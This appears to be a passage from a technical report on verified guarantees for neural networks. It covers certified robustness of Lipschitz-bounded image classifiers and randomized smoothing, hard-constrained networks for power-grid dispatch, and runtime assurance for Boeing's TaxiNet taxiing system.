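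With *m* = 0.5 and *L* = 1, the guaranteed distance is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. Researchers commonly test at 36/255, or about 0.14, so this image passes easily. A lead of 0.2 would have been just enough. The test distance is small, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by about two-thirds of a step each.

A lead can't be interpreted without knowing *L*. Multiplying all scores by ten makes both the lead and *L* ten times larger, so the guaranteed distance stays the same. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 on one photograph, but changing the image by only about 0.07 eliminated it. A network with *L* = 1 was guaranteed to keep the same label for that photograph under any change of up to about 0.24.

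The guarantee is that the network's label will stay the same within the certified distance, even if that label is wrong. If the network mistakes a truck for a bird, it will label every image within that distance a bird too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen distance. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly.

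### Building the limit into the layers

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a finished network is too hard in general, so designers bound each layer instead. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. The bound for the whole network is the product of the layers' bounds, which can grow quickly with depth. Twenty layers with a bound of 1.5 each give a network bound of about 3,300, and a lead of 0.5 would then certify a distance of only 0.0001.

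The product can also be far higher than the true constant. Suppose a layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Most designers of bounded networks keep the Lipschitz constant of every layer at 1 and make the layer's weights orthogonal, or nearly so. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W* and adds fixed numbers, which cancel when one output is subtracted from another. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which *W* stretches any input, called the spectral norm. Dividing *W* by its spectral norm brings the constant down to 1, but *W* may then shrink some inputs to almost nothing. An orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation or a reflection, preserves every length, so the bounds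 do not become looser from layer to layer.

The activation functions between layers must not stretch distances either. ReLUs meet this condition but erase differences among negative inputs. Many bounded networks instead sort pairs of numbers by size or take absolute values, which loses less information. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that sorting works better than the ReLU in practice.

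Training must keep the weights orthogonal. Lai and colleagues enforce this with a hard constraint rather than a penalty, computing the weights as *W* = *I* − 2*V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ. Here *I* is the identity matrix, and training can set *V* freely as long as its columns are linearly independent. If *V* has a single column, *W* reflects the input across the hyperplane perpendicular to that column, which preserves the input's length.

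*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts from orthogonal weight matrices and makes every training step a small rotation. It approximates the rotations to save time. After each pass through the training data, it replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to stop approximation errors from accumulating.

Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no Lipschitz constant in its standard form. It multiplies parts of the input by each other, and a product such as *x* · *x* changes faster as *x* grows, so no single *L* bounds its sensitivity for all inputs. LipNeXt instead passes information across the image by shifting some values to neighbouring positions, which preserves lengths. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of other image networks.

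A network with *L* = 1 can still have tiny leads, which make its certificates correct but useless. Developers therefore often subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score during training, so that this class has to lead by more than that amount. Lai and colleagues also give less weight to images that already have a large lead, so that training focuses on the others.

### When the bound itself is wrong

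A certificate is only as reliable as the value of *L* used to compute it. One common method of computing the spectral norm approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, *L* is too small, which makes the certified distance too large.

Brau and colleagues also describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable faults in the published code of an earlier bounded network. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits as robust to changes within a distance of 1.58, although many adversarial examples existed within that distance.

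Rounding can make a certificate false even if the certifying program is flawless. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports false certificates from a formally verified program. The program computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results. An adversary who controls the weights can cause such errors on ordinary test images at standard distances. Murray bounds the rounding error separately and accounts for it in the certificate. Brau and colleagues raise a similar concern about LipNeXt, whose developers used low-precision arithmetic to speed up training. LipNeXt's record scores, reported below, therefore assume that rounding has not pushed *L* above 1.

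### What each of three methods promises

No change within the certified distance can alter a bounded network's answer for a given image. This guarantee holds with certainty if *L* is correct, and computing the distance takes a single run of the network.

Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee and works with any existing classifier. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them and takes a vote. Nearby images produce nearly the same mix of noisy copies, so a small change can shift the vote only a little. If the winning class receives a share *p*ₐ of the votes and the runner-up *p*ᵦ, the certified distance is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ)), where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

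The formula requires the true shares, but the system can only estimate them from a sample. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even a unanimous vote then proves only that the true share is above about 99.93%, so with σ = 0.5 the certified distance cannot exceed 1.6.

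Hu and colleagues consider this chance of error unacceptable for security-critical uses. That seems too strict as a general rule, since the first section's aircraft also relied on components with measured failure rates, and using more copies can reduce the error. The amount of computation is a more serious obstacle. Certifying every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video with 10,000 copies per frame would require running the classifier 300,000 times a second. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the requirement higher, at tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so a team loses that guarantee if it deploys the classifier without the noise.

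In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. The search can miss the worst change, so the method does not prove that the network will withstand all small changes. Developers can claim only that the attacks they tried failed on a certain share of test images. Kailkhura notes that researchers broke almost all empirical defences of this kind soon after publication, although adversarial training has held up better than most.

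### Results in 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that bounded networks and smoothing currently give the best certified results for Euclidean distance. Researchers usually compare them on CIFAR-10, which has 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. All certified results in the table use Euclidean distance. The figures for ordinary networks are approximate and refer to the most accurate of those networks.

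| Data set | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Distance | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, no constraint | about 99% | none | – | varies |
| CIFAR-10 | Lai and colleagues, bounded* | 87.2% | 78.3% | 36/255 (0.14) | 68 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, bounded* | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 (0.14) | 512 million |
| CIFAR-10 | The same network* | 92.7% | 55.8% | 108/255 (0.42) | 512 million |
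| CIFAR-10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% | 0.5 | not given |
| ImageNet | Ordinary, no constraint | about 90% | none | – | varies |
| ImageNet | Lai and colleagues, bounded* | 52.3% | 40.7% | 36/255 (0.14) | 86 million |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, bounded | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 (0.14) | 2 billion |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, trained for a larger distance | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 | 2 billion |
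| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues, smoothing | 79% | 64% | 1 | 639 million |

\* Trained with additional computer-generated images.

On ImageNet at a distance of 1, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as the bounded network. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, but the difference is far larger. Their system combines an ordinary classifier of 87 million parameters with a noise-removing network of 552 million, so the classifier can use attention and does not have to limit *L*. On CIFAR-10, smoothing certifies more images at 0.5 than the bounded network does at 0.42, but smoothing's ordinary accuracy is more than 17 points lower.

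The best adversarially trained network withstood known attacks on 74% of CIFAR-10 images, according to Brau and colleagues. They do not say which distance measure this figure uses, so it cannot be compared with the certified scores. The network's developers used 300 million generated images to train it. They estimated that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around a billion times as much computing.

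### How much accuracy the guarantee costs

In principle, the guarantee should reduce accuracy very little at a distance of 36/255. A loss is unavoidable only where two images of different classes lie within twice the certified distance of each other, because the classifier would have to assign both classes to the image halfway between them. Two CIFAR-10 images that close differ by little more than one brightness step per value on average, and photographs of different objects are almost never that similar.

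If the classes are further apart, a function with *L* = 1 can separate them. With two classes, one such function is the distance to the boundary between them, counted as negative on one side. Brau and colleagues report proofs that certain bounded networks can come arbitrarily close to any function with *L* = 1 and a single output. It is not known whether this also holds for several outputs. The proofs also don't show that a network of practical size is enough, or that training would find the right weights.

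Lai and colleagues attribute the loss in practice to limited capacity. They prove a lower limit on an error measure that counts both wrong answers and correct answers whose lead is too small. As *L* shrinks relative to the required lead, the network can fit fewer patterns and this limit rises. This result explains why training cannot enlarge the leads of all images at once, but it does not show how many correct answers a bounded network has to lose.

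Developers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for larger certified distances. Hu and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks of the same size, one for a distance of 36/255 and the other for 1, and the second was 16 points less accurate on unaltered images. In *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained for accuracy classified 85% of images correctly but certified none, while one trained for robustness classified 71% correctly and certified 47%.

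Since 2021, larger networks and more data have helped bounded-sensitivity classifiers approach the accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. The gap has shrunk from about 24 percentage points to about 6. An orthogonal network from 2021 had an ordinary accuracy of 74.6% and certified 61.4% of images at 36/255. Hu and colleagues later raised the certified accuracy of a 256-million-parameter network from 73.2% to 79.2% by adding generated images to its training data. Doubling the network's size raised it further to 81.7%, but added less than one point at 108/255.

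On ImageNet, a gap of about 33 points remains. Lai and colleagues' network certified 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with two million of them. The higher figure is almost as much as Hu and colleagues achieved with 23 times as many parameters and no generated images. Nobody seems to have combined generated images with a network that large.

Hu and colleagues also tested networks of different widths and depths on 400 ImageNet classes, at a distance of 1. Making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off, but going from 64 layers to 128 did not help. More data brings diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

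### Pixel distance and changes in the real world

Critics of these certificates object that small pixel distances have little to do with the changes a camera encounters in use, and two examples from CIFAR-10 support them. Placing a white patch of 3 × 3 pixels on a black part of an image changes 27 values from 0 to 1, a distance of √27, or about 5.2. Brighter light that raises every value by 0.1 produces a distance of about 5.5. Both are more than 35 times the usual test distance. A new viewpoint also changes almost every pixel.

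The certificates do not cover every invisible change. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Changing each by a single brightness step, which nobody would notice, moves the image a distance of 1.5. This is above the largest distance in the table and more than ten times 36/255.

A classifier that resists small input changes does not necessarily categorize images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports this conclusion from a study of 21 robust ImageNet classifiers.

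One reply is to describe the real change mathematically and prove the property for that change instead. For a rotation, the specification could cover every angle between −5 and 5 degrees, because a formula gives each pixel's value at each angle. Kailkhura claims his laboratory's methods, which compute bounds on a network's output, can handle geometric changes and "any shift that can be modelled", but his certified accuracies are only for limited pixel changes and for word substitutions in text. Fog on a wet road has no such formula, and a simulation would need evidence that it matches real fog.

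Another reply is to measure input changes with a different distance. Researchers have extended smoothing to other kinds of change, and the argument that leads to *m*/(√2·*L*) also applies to inputs other than images, although the factor √2 changes with the distance. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier whose certificates cover up to a certain number of edits to the input. Counting edits also suits malware better than summing squared differences. But an attacker can often add thousands of harmless instructions to a program, so a certificate for a few edits would provide little protection.

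The existing certificates are most useful where something else already limits how much the input can change. Sensor noise on an inspection line is one example, provided engineers have measured the noise and its total stays below the certified distance. An attacker with a projector faces no such limit, so the safety case for a surveillance camera would need other evidence against that attack.

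## Power-grid dispatch: networks whose outputs must obey physical limits

Every few minutes, grid operators decide how much power each generator should produce. They want the cheapest combination that matches demand, keeps every generator within its limits and overloads no line. Engineers call this problem optimal power flow and normally use an optimisation program, called a solver, to work it out. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) explains that uncertain demand and generation force operators to solve the problem more often and for many scenarios, which takes a lot of computing.

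A neural network can learn from examples to imitate the solver. Given the demand at each point of the grid, it produces a dispatch (a list of generator outputs) in a small fraction of the solver's time. But a dispatch that falls 10 MW short of demand is physically impossible as it stands, and one that sets a generator slightly too high in the wrong place can overload a line. These requirements are easy to write as equations, unlike "there is a car in this image", so designers can build them into the network.

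### Why a penalty leaves violations

The simplest way to train a network to stay within the limits is to add a penalty to its training loss, usually a weight λ times the square of each violation. Suppose one more megawatt costs $40 and a shortfall of *s* megawatts adds a penalty of λ*s*². Leaving out *s* megawatts saves 40*s* dollars, so the loss is lowest when 40 = 2λ*s*, or *s* = 20/λ. The shortfall is 2 MW with λ = 10 and 0.02 MW with λ = 1,000. No finite λ brings it to zero, even if training finds the exact minimum.

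Training is imperfect and covers only a sample of possible demands. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) add in *Πnet* that good performance depends on penalty weights, which are hard to tune.

Designers can instead use a hard constraint, which rules out violations. They can enforce it by computing some outputs from the others, moving each proposed dispatch to a permitted one, or restricting the form of the network.

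### Computing one output from the others

A grid might have a demand of 150 MW and three generators that can produce at most 70, 60 and 40 MW. The network could output values for only the first two, and a fixed formula would set the third to 150 minus their sum. This construction, called completion, ensures that the total always equals demand.

If the network outputs 60 and 50 MW, the third generator has to produce 40 MW, which is its limit. If the network outputs 55 and 50 MW, the third has to produce 45 MW, which it cannot do. Completion guarantees the balance but puts all of the network's error on one generator. Venzke and colleagues used this method, and in 18 of the 35 networks they examined, the worst violation of a generator limit was at the generator that made up the difference.

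### Projecting a proposal onto the permitted set

Projection replaces the network's output with the nearest permitted dispatch. Suppose the network outputs 60, 50 and 30 MW, which is 10 MW too little. If distance is the sum of squared changes, the nearest balanced dispatch adds the same amount to each generator. Adding 3.3 MW to each gives a distance of about 33, whereas adding all 10 MW to one generator gives 100. The projected dispatch is 63.3, 53.3 and 33.3 MW, which meets the demand and all three limits.

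Sometimes equal shares would break a limit. If the network outputs 55, 50 and 39 MW, adding 2 MW to each would push the third generator to 41 MW, above its 40 MW limit. The projection sets that generator to 40 MW and divides the remaining 5 MW equally between the other two, giving 57.5, 52.5 and 40 MW.

A line limit adds another condition. Suppose the first two generators share a single line to the city, which can carry 115 MW. The dispatch of 63.3, 53.3 and 33.3 MW would put 116.7 MW on it. The nearest dispatch that also respects the line limit is 62.5, 52.5 and 35 MW. This is still easy to calculate because all the conditions are linear, which makes the set of permitted dispatches convex: the straight line between any two permitted dispatches contains only permitted dispatches. A convex set has exactly one point nearest to any given dispatch.

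Real grids have too many conditions to solve by hand. The projection layer of Grontas and colleagues handles them by alternating between two simple projections, one onto the equations and one onto the permitted ranges. In theory this converges to the nearest point, but in practice it stops after a fixed number of rounds. The equations then hold exactly, but limits such as the 115 MW may hold only approximately. Engineers could compensate by giving the layer a slightly lower limit if they can bound the remaining error.

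A quicker substitute can miss the target. *Refining Graphical Neural Network Predictions Using Flow Matching for Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes a procedure that cuts each output to its limits, distributes the missing power in proportion to each generator's range, and repeats this up to 15 times. For the proposal of 60, 50 and 30 MW, it works in one round, adding 4.1, 3.5 and 2.4 MW if every generator can go down to zero. But if the proposal is 70, 60 and 10 MW, only the third generator has room to increase. It receives just 40/170 of the missing power in each round, because the other two are still assigned their usual shares, which they cannot use. After 15 rounds, the dispatch is still about 0.18 MW short, far more than the procedure's tolerance of 0.005 MW. Distributing the power according to the room each generator has left would close the gap in one round.

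### Restricting the form of the network

Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021) point out in *DC3* that common network layers already impose simple constraints. A softmax layer outputs positive shares that add up to one, so multiplying them by 150 MW always gives a balanced dispatch. But shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would require 75 MW from the generator that can produce only 70 MW. A sigmoid, which squeezes any number into a fixed range, keeps each generator within its limits but does not make the outputs add up to demand.

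A monotonic network never lowers its output when an input rises. Designers can build one by allowing only weights of zero or more, since multiplying by such weights, adding the products and replacing negative sums with zero all preserve order. If power lines had no limits, this design would suit a network that estimates the cost of serving a given demand. With line limits, an increase in demand at one point can force a cheap generator elsewhere to produce less, and a monotonic network that sets the generator's output could not make that reduction.

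Symmetric networks treat equivalent situations alike. Convolutional layers, for example, apply the same weights at every position in an image, so shifting the image shifts their output by the same amount. A network that applies the same weights at every junction of a grid likewise gives the same answer no matter how engineers number the junctions.

A network can also be built to obey a conservation law. In one design, which Donti and colleagues cite, the network computes a single number, the energy *H*, from a system's position *q* and momentum *p*. The predicted motion then follows d*q*/d*t* = ∂*H*/∂*p* and d*p*/d*t* = −∂*H*/∂*q*. *H* therefore changes at the rate (∂*H*/∂*q*)(∂*H*/∂*p*) − (∂*H*/∂*p*)(∂*H*/∂*q*), which is zero for any weights. However, the learned *H* may differ from the true energy, and conserving energy is wrong for a machine with friction, which should lose it.

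### Why the full power equations are harder

The examples so far use a linear version of the problem, called the DC approximation, which ignores losses and treats voltages as constant. Real grids carry alternating current (AC), and the power entering or leaving each junction, or bus, depends on products of voltages, so the permitted set is no longer convex.

Because power lines lose energy, the average of two balanced dispatches may not be balanced. Suppose a line that carries *f* megawatts loses *f*²/5,000 of them. A dispatch that sends 20 MW along it must generate an extra 0.08 MW to cover the loss, and one that sends 120 MW must generate an extra 2.88 MW. The average of these two dispatches sends 70 MW and includes 1.48 MW for losses, but the line loses only 0.98 MW, so the average generates 0.5 MW too much. Since points on the straight line between two permitted points may not be permitted,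 a search for the nearest permitted point may stop at one that is the nearest in its neighbourhood but not the nearest overall.

Finding even one operating point that satisfies the grid's physical limits can be difficult. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) cites a proof that this task is NP-hard on grids without loops, so no known method is fast in every case. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) notes that projection may add significant computing time, which would offset some of the neural network's speed advantage.

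DC3, a method by Donti and colleagues, uses a network to output some of the variables and completes the rest with Newton's method, which solves equations step by step. It then corrects any violation of the limits by taking a few small steps that reduce the violation while still satisfying the equations. These steps provably converge when the constraints are linear. For AC grids there is no such proof, and the program took only five steps, so DC3 does not guarantee that its outputs obey the limits.

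Another method starts from a dispatch already known to be safe. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) draws a straight line from this safe point to the network's proposal and tests whether the midpoint is permitted. If it is, the search continues in the half nearer the proposal. If not, it continues in the half nearer the safe point. Ten tests narrow the search to about a thousandth of the line's length. The program returns either a point that has passed the test or the safe point itself.

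Finding a safe point quickly whenever demand changes is difficult because the AC equations provide no formula for one. The paper therefore replaces the permitted set with a smaller convex set inside it, for which a formula exists. The smaller set can exclude some permitted dispatches, but it never includes a dispatch that violates the limits.

### Results from 2020 to 2025

Venzke and colleagues were the first to compute worst-case guarantees for networks that imitate the solver. They used the DC approximation on grids with 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They wrote each trained network as an optimisation problem, with a binary variable for each ReLU that could be either active or inactive, and searched for the demand that causes the largest violation.

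On the 118-bus grid, the largest violation of a generator limit in 100,000 samples was 149 MW. The search found one of 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. The worst line overload it found was 33 times the largest in the samples. On the 57-bus grid, the search found no demand that would overload a line. Across all the grids, the worst violations it found were on average 6.7 times as large as the worst in the samples, even though the samples included the training data.

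One shortcut weakens these guarantees, which Venzke and colleagues call exact. To save time, they assumed that any unit that was always active or always inactive in the samples would stay that way for every possible demand. This assumption fixed the state of more than half of the units. The search excluded any demand that would switch one of them, so a larger violation than the one it found could exist.

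The worst cases occurred at the edges of the demand range. When the team checked the same networks on a range 8 percentage points narrower at each end, the worst cases on three grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size. Engineers can therefore train a network on a wider range than they intend to use it on.

Donti and colleagues tested DC3 on a 57-bus AC grid in 2021. In 97 of 100 cases, its dispatches cost on average 0.22% more than the solver's. In the other three, they cost up to 5.5% less than the optimum, but only because they slightly violated the constraints. A network that the same team trained with penalties alone produced dispatches about 3% cheaper than the optimum because they did not satisfy the power equations.

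DC3 was about ten times as fast as the solver when DC3 ran on a GPU and the solver ran on a CPU. With both on a CPU, DC3 took 0.91 seconds and the solver took 0.95 seconds.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive AC results, with tests on grids of up to 793 buses. It compares two designs. In the first, the network outputs generator settings, and a conventional power-flow program solves for the resulting voltages and line flows without looking for the cheapest dispatch. In the second, the network outputs the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas give all the other quantities.

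The first design balances the grid exactly whenever the power-flow program finds a solution, but verifiers cannot analyze that program's repeated steps, so nothing is proved about voltages and line flows away from the generators. The second is hundreds of times faster still and can be verified, but its voltages do not match the demand exactly. On the 793-bus grid, total power was off by little more than 1%, but the error at individual loads averaged 15%. Lines with very low resistance to flow can also magnify small voltage errors. In one example from Giraud and colleagues, a 1% voltage error on such a line produces a current error of 50 times the grid's standard unit.

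The team added a new training penalty that uses bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the worst violation over the whole demand range, rather than measuring violations on sample demands. Training then reduces that limit. On the 793-bus grid, this lowered the guaranteed maximum voltage violation from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. Much of the 53 may come from loose bounds, since the network with that guarantee never exceeded a voltage limit by more than about 0.01 times nominal in tests. On the 57-bus grid, the new training eliminated line overloads.

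Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all operating constraints for large AC networks. Verification here means proving a ceiling on the size of each violation, so violations may still occur. The ceiling for voltage is 35% of nominal beyond the limit, which would be dangerous, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that it may need to be lowered further before wide use. The largest voltage violation found in tests was 5%, so the true worst case lies between 5% and 35%.

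For generators, they suggest cutting the outputs to their limits. But in the three-generator example, cutting a proposed 75 MW to 70 MW leaves the grid 5 MW short. Another generator has to supply the difference, which changes line flows and voltages. The proof doesn't cover these changes because it applies only to the values before the cut.

In the table, the results for Giraud and colleagues are for networks trained with the new penalty.

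| Network | Grid | Speed-up over solver | Cost compared with solver | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and colleagues, completion | DC, 9–300 buses | not reported | within 0.1% on average | worst cases up to 23.5% of maximum load |
| Donti and colleagues, DC3 | AC, 57 buses | about 10 | 0.22% higher in 97 of 100 cases | slight, in 3 of 100 cases |
| Donti and colleagues, penalties only | AC, 57 buses | about 950 | about 3% lower | power equations not satisfied |
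| Giraud and colleagues, generator settings | AC, 57–793 buses | 40–140 | differs by 0.2–3.1% | balance exact, some line overloads in tests |
| Giraud and colleagues, voltages | AC, 57–793 buses | 6,780–60,397 | differs by 1.2–4.2% | average error at individual loads 2–15% |

### Verifiable input regions at Los Alamos

Verification usually checks whether a network is safe for a given range of inputs. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Texas instead looked for the inputs for which a given network is safe. *Artificial Intelligence for Mission* (Lawrence, 2024) lists "mathematically verifiable input regions" among the tools of the laboratory's AI project, alongside learning for grid control. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024), which the same project funded, explains how to compute these regions.

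The program starts from a demand for which the network's answer is acceptable and searches for the nearest demand that makes an output exceed its limit. Every demand closer to the starting point than that one is safe. The program can then move the starting point to find a larger safe region, or join many safe regions.

The team tested the method on a 9-bus grid with three loads of 125, 90 and 100 MW. Each load could move independently by about 16 MW in either direction without any output exceeding its limit. A calculation from the network's Lipschitz constant, like the one for image classifiers, guaranteed only 4.5 MW. Operators could use the network while all three loads stayed within the 16 MW range, and call the solver otherwise. But the test grid was tiny, and the specification covered only upper limits on the outputs, not line flows or losses.

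### Is the network worth using?

A neural network may not be worth using for a single dispatch on a small grid, because a conventional solver needed about a second for Donti and colleagues' 57-bus grid, and operators have minutes. A network is more useful for screening thousands of possible situations, such as different combinations of wind and demand. An occasional error also does less harm in screening than in a dispatch that goes straight to the generators.

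Operators who want both speed and safety can let a fast network propose a dispatch, check it with a power-flow program, and run the full solver if the check fails. The guarantee then depends on the checking program and its model of the grid, so the network itself needs no proof. The 40- to 140-fold speed-ups that Giraud and colleagues report for their first design include the time for the power-flow calculation but not the time to solve rejected cases again.

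Running the solver on rejected proposals can take up most of the computing time. Suppose the network and the check take 1% of the solver's time. If 5% of proposals fail, the average time is 6% of the solver's, a 17-fold speed-up. If half fail, the process is only about twice as fast as the solver alone. Each rejected case also takes slightly longer than using the solver alone, so an operator with a strict deadline still needs enough computing power to run the solver every time. Hard constraints can reduce the number of rejections, which makes them useful even where a check follows.

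An unconstrained network's proposal may not even be a useful starting point for the solver. When Donti and colleagues tried this, the proposals were too far from a permitted dispatch to help.

### What a permitted dispatch leaves open

A dispatch can meet every limit and still cost more than necessary. Suppose the three generators in the example charge $20, $30 and $50 per megawatt-hour, and the line limit does not apply. The projected dispatch of 63.3, 53.3 and 33.3 MW costs about $4,533 an hour. Running the two cheaper generators at full power, with 20 MW from the third, costs $4,200. Projection finds the dispatch nearest to the proposal, not the cheapest one, so the cost depends on how good the proposal was. Venzke and colleagues also bounded the extra cost, at 1.6% to 3.8% in the worst case, but only on grids of up to 118 buses. On the two larger grids, the calculation did not finish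 within three hours.

All these guarantees use the grid equations as their environment model. Venzke and colleagues assume that the layout of the grid never changes. If the 115 MW line in the example is actually two identical parallel lines and one fails, the other has to carry twice its rated load. Operators therefore usually require a dispatch to remain safe after the loss of any single line, but the optimisation problems in these studies do not include this condition. The guarantees also do not cover how quickly generators can move from one dispatch to the next, which Giraud and colleagues leave to future work.

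A faulty or falsified demand reading also makes the constraint ineffective. If the true demand is 160 MW but the meters read 150 MW, the projection will produce exactly 150 MW. Automatic generator controls normally make up small differences within seconds, but they bypass the projection, so the grid ends up at a dispatch that nobody has checked.

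## Aircraft taxiing by camera: a learned component with a verified safety backup

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway or taxiway from camera images. It outputs the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between its nose and the centreline. A hand-written controller turns these into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

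Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The programme aims to assure vehicles with learned components during both design and operation, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) calls TaxiNet a simple prototype that is not intended for deployment. TaxiNet is still a useful case because several teams have analysed the same task with very different methods.

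### Specifying the position instead of the picture

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied a version of TaxiNet that takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Each image is a list of 216,000 numbers, whereas an ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input. To specify that TaxiNet "sees the centreline correctly", engineers would have to define which lists show a runway, including runways at dawn, in rain or with worn paint. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) confirms that no established method exists for describing the range of real-world images mathematically.

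The requirement that the aircraft stay on the taxiway is easy to specify. Păsăreanu and colleagues require the cross-track error *p* to satisfy |*p*| ≤ 8 metres and the heading error *θ* to satisfy |*θ*| ≤ 35 degrees, because beyond that angle the aircraft is hard to manoeuvre. Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues a stricter requirement, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

Safety depends on how the network's errors affect the aircraft's path over time. If the network misreads a single image by 3 metres, the error hardly moves the aircraft off course, provided the next estimate is right. But if the network is always wrong by 2 metres in the same direction, the controller will hold the aircraft 2 metres off the centreline, permanently violating the 1.5-metre requirement. A specification therefore has to cover the whole loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft.

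### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance, as described in the first section, adds a monitor, a switch and a simple backup controller to an unproved primary controller. Engineers must prove that the backup, starting from any state in which it may take over, keeps the vehicle safe, and that the switch always gives the backup control before the vehicle leaves those states.

The US Air Force already uses such a system on F-16 fighters. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how it saved a student pilot in May 2016. He fainted during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was the pilot, but the proof does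 not depend on how the primary controller works, so a neural network could take his place.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that do not yet break a rule and states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall, but can no longer avoid it. The backup must therefore take over while it can still prevent a violation.

For a vehicle moving towards a line at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s every second, the geofence calculation gives a braking distance of 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres. A half-second delay before the backup responds adds 5 metres, so the backup must be triggered at least 15 metres before the line. If it is triggered at 14 metres, the vehicle will cross the line at about 3 m/s.

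### Barrier functions

Engineers can express the safe region with a barrier function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the vehicle. The function is zero or positive only in states from which the vehicle can stay safe. For the braking vehicle, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, where *d* is the distance to the line and *v* is its speed. This is the geofence certificate from the first section with a braking rate of 5 m/s².

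To keep the vehicle in the safe region, the controller must never let *h* fall below zero. Choosing a command for which d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 whenever *h* = 0 is enough. Engineers often use a stronger condition that applies throughout the region, d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*, where α is a positive constant. The closer *h* is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. At time *t*, *h* is at least *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which is never negative if *h* starts at zero or above.

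If the vehicle brakes at a rate *b*, *h* changes at the rate *v*(*b*/5 − 1). With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes *b* ≥ 5(1 − *h*/*v*). A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and 20 metres from the line, where *h* = 10, does not have to brake. At 15 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 metres it must brake fully. These figures leave out the half-second delay, which requires extra margin.

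A safety filter can apply this condition continuously. It passes on the primary controller's command if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does, much as the projection layer did for power dispatch. Hobbs and colleagues say such filters intervene more smoothly than a switch that replaces the primary controller. In the example, however, the filter can start to brake up to 20 metres from the line, 10 metres before full braking becomes necessary.

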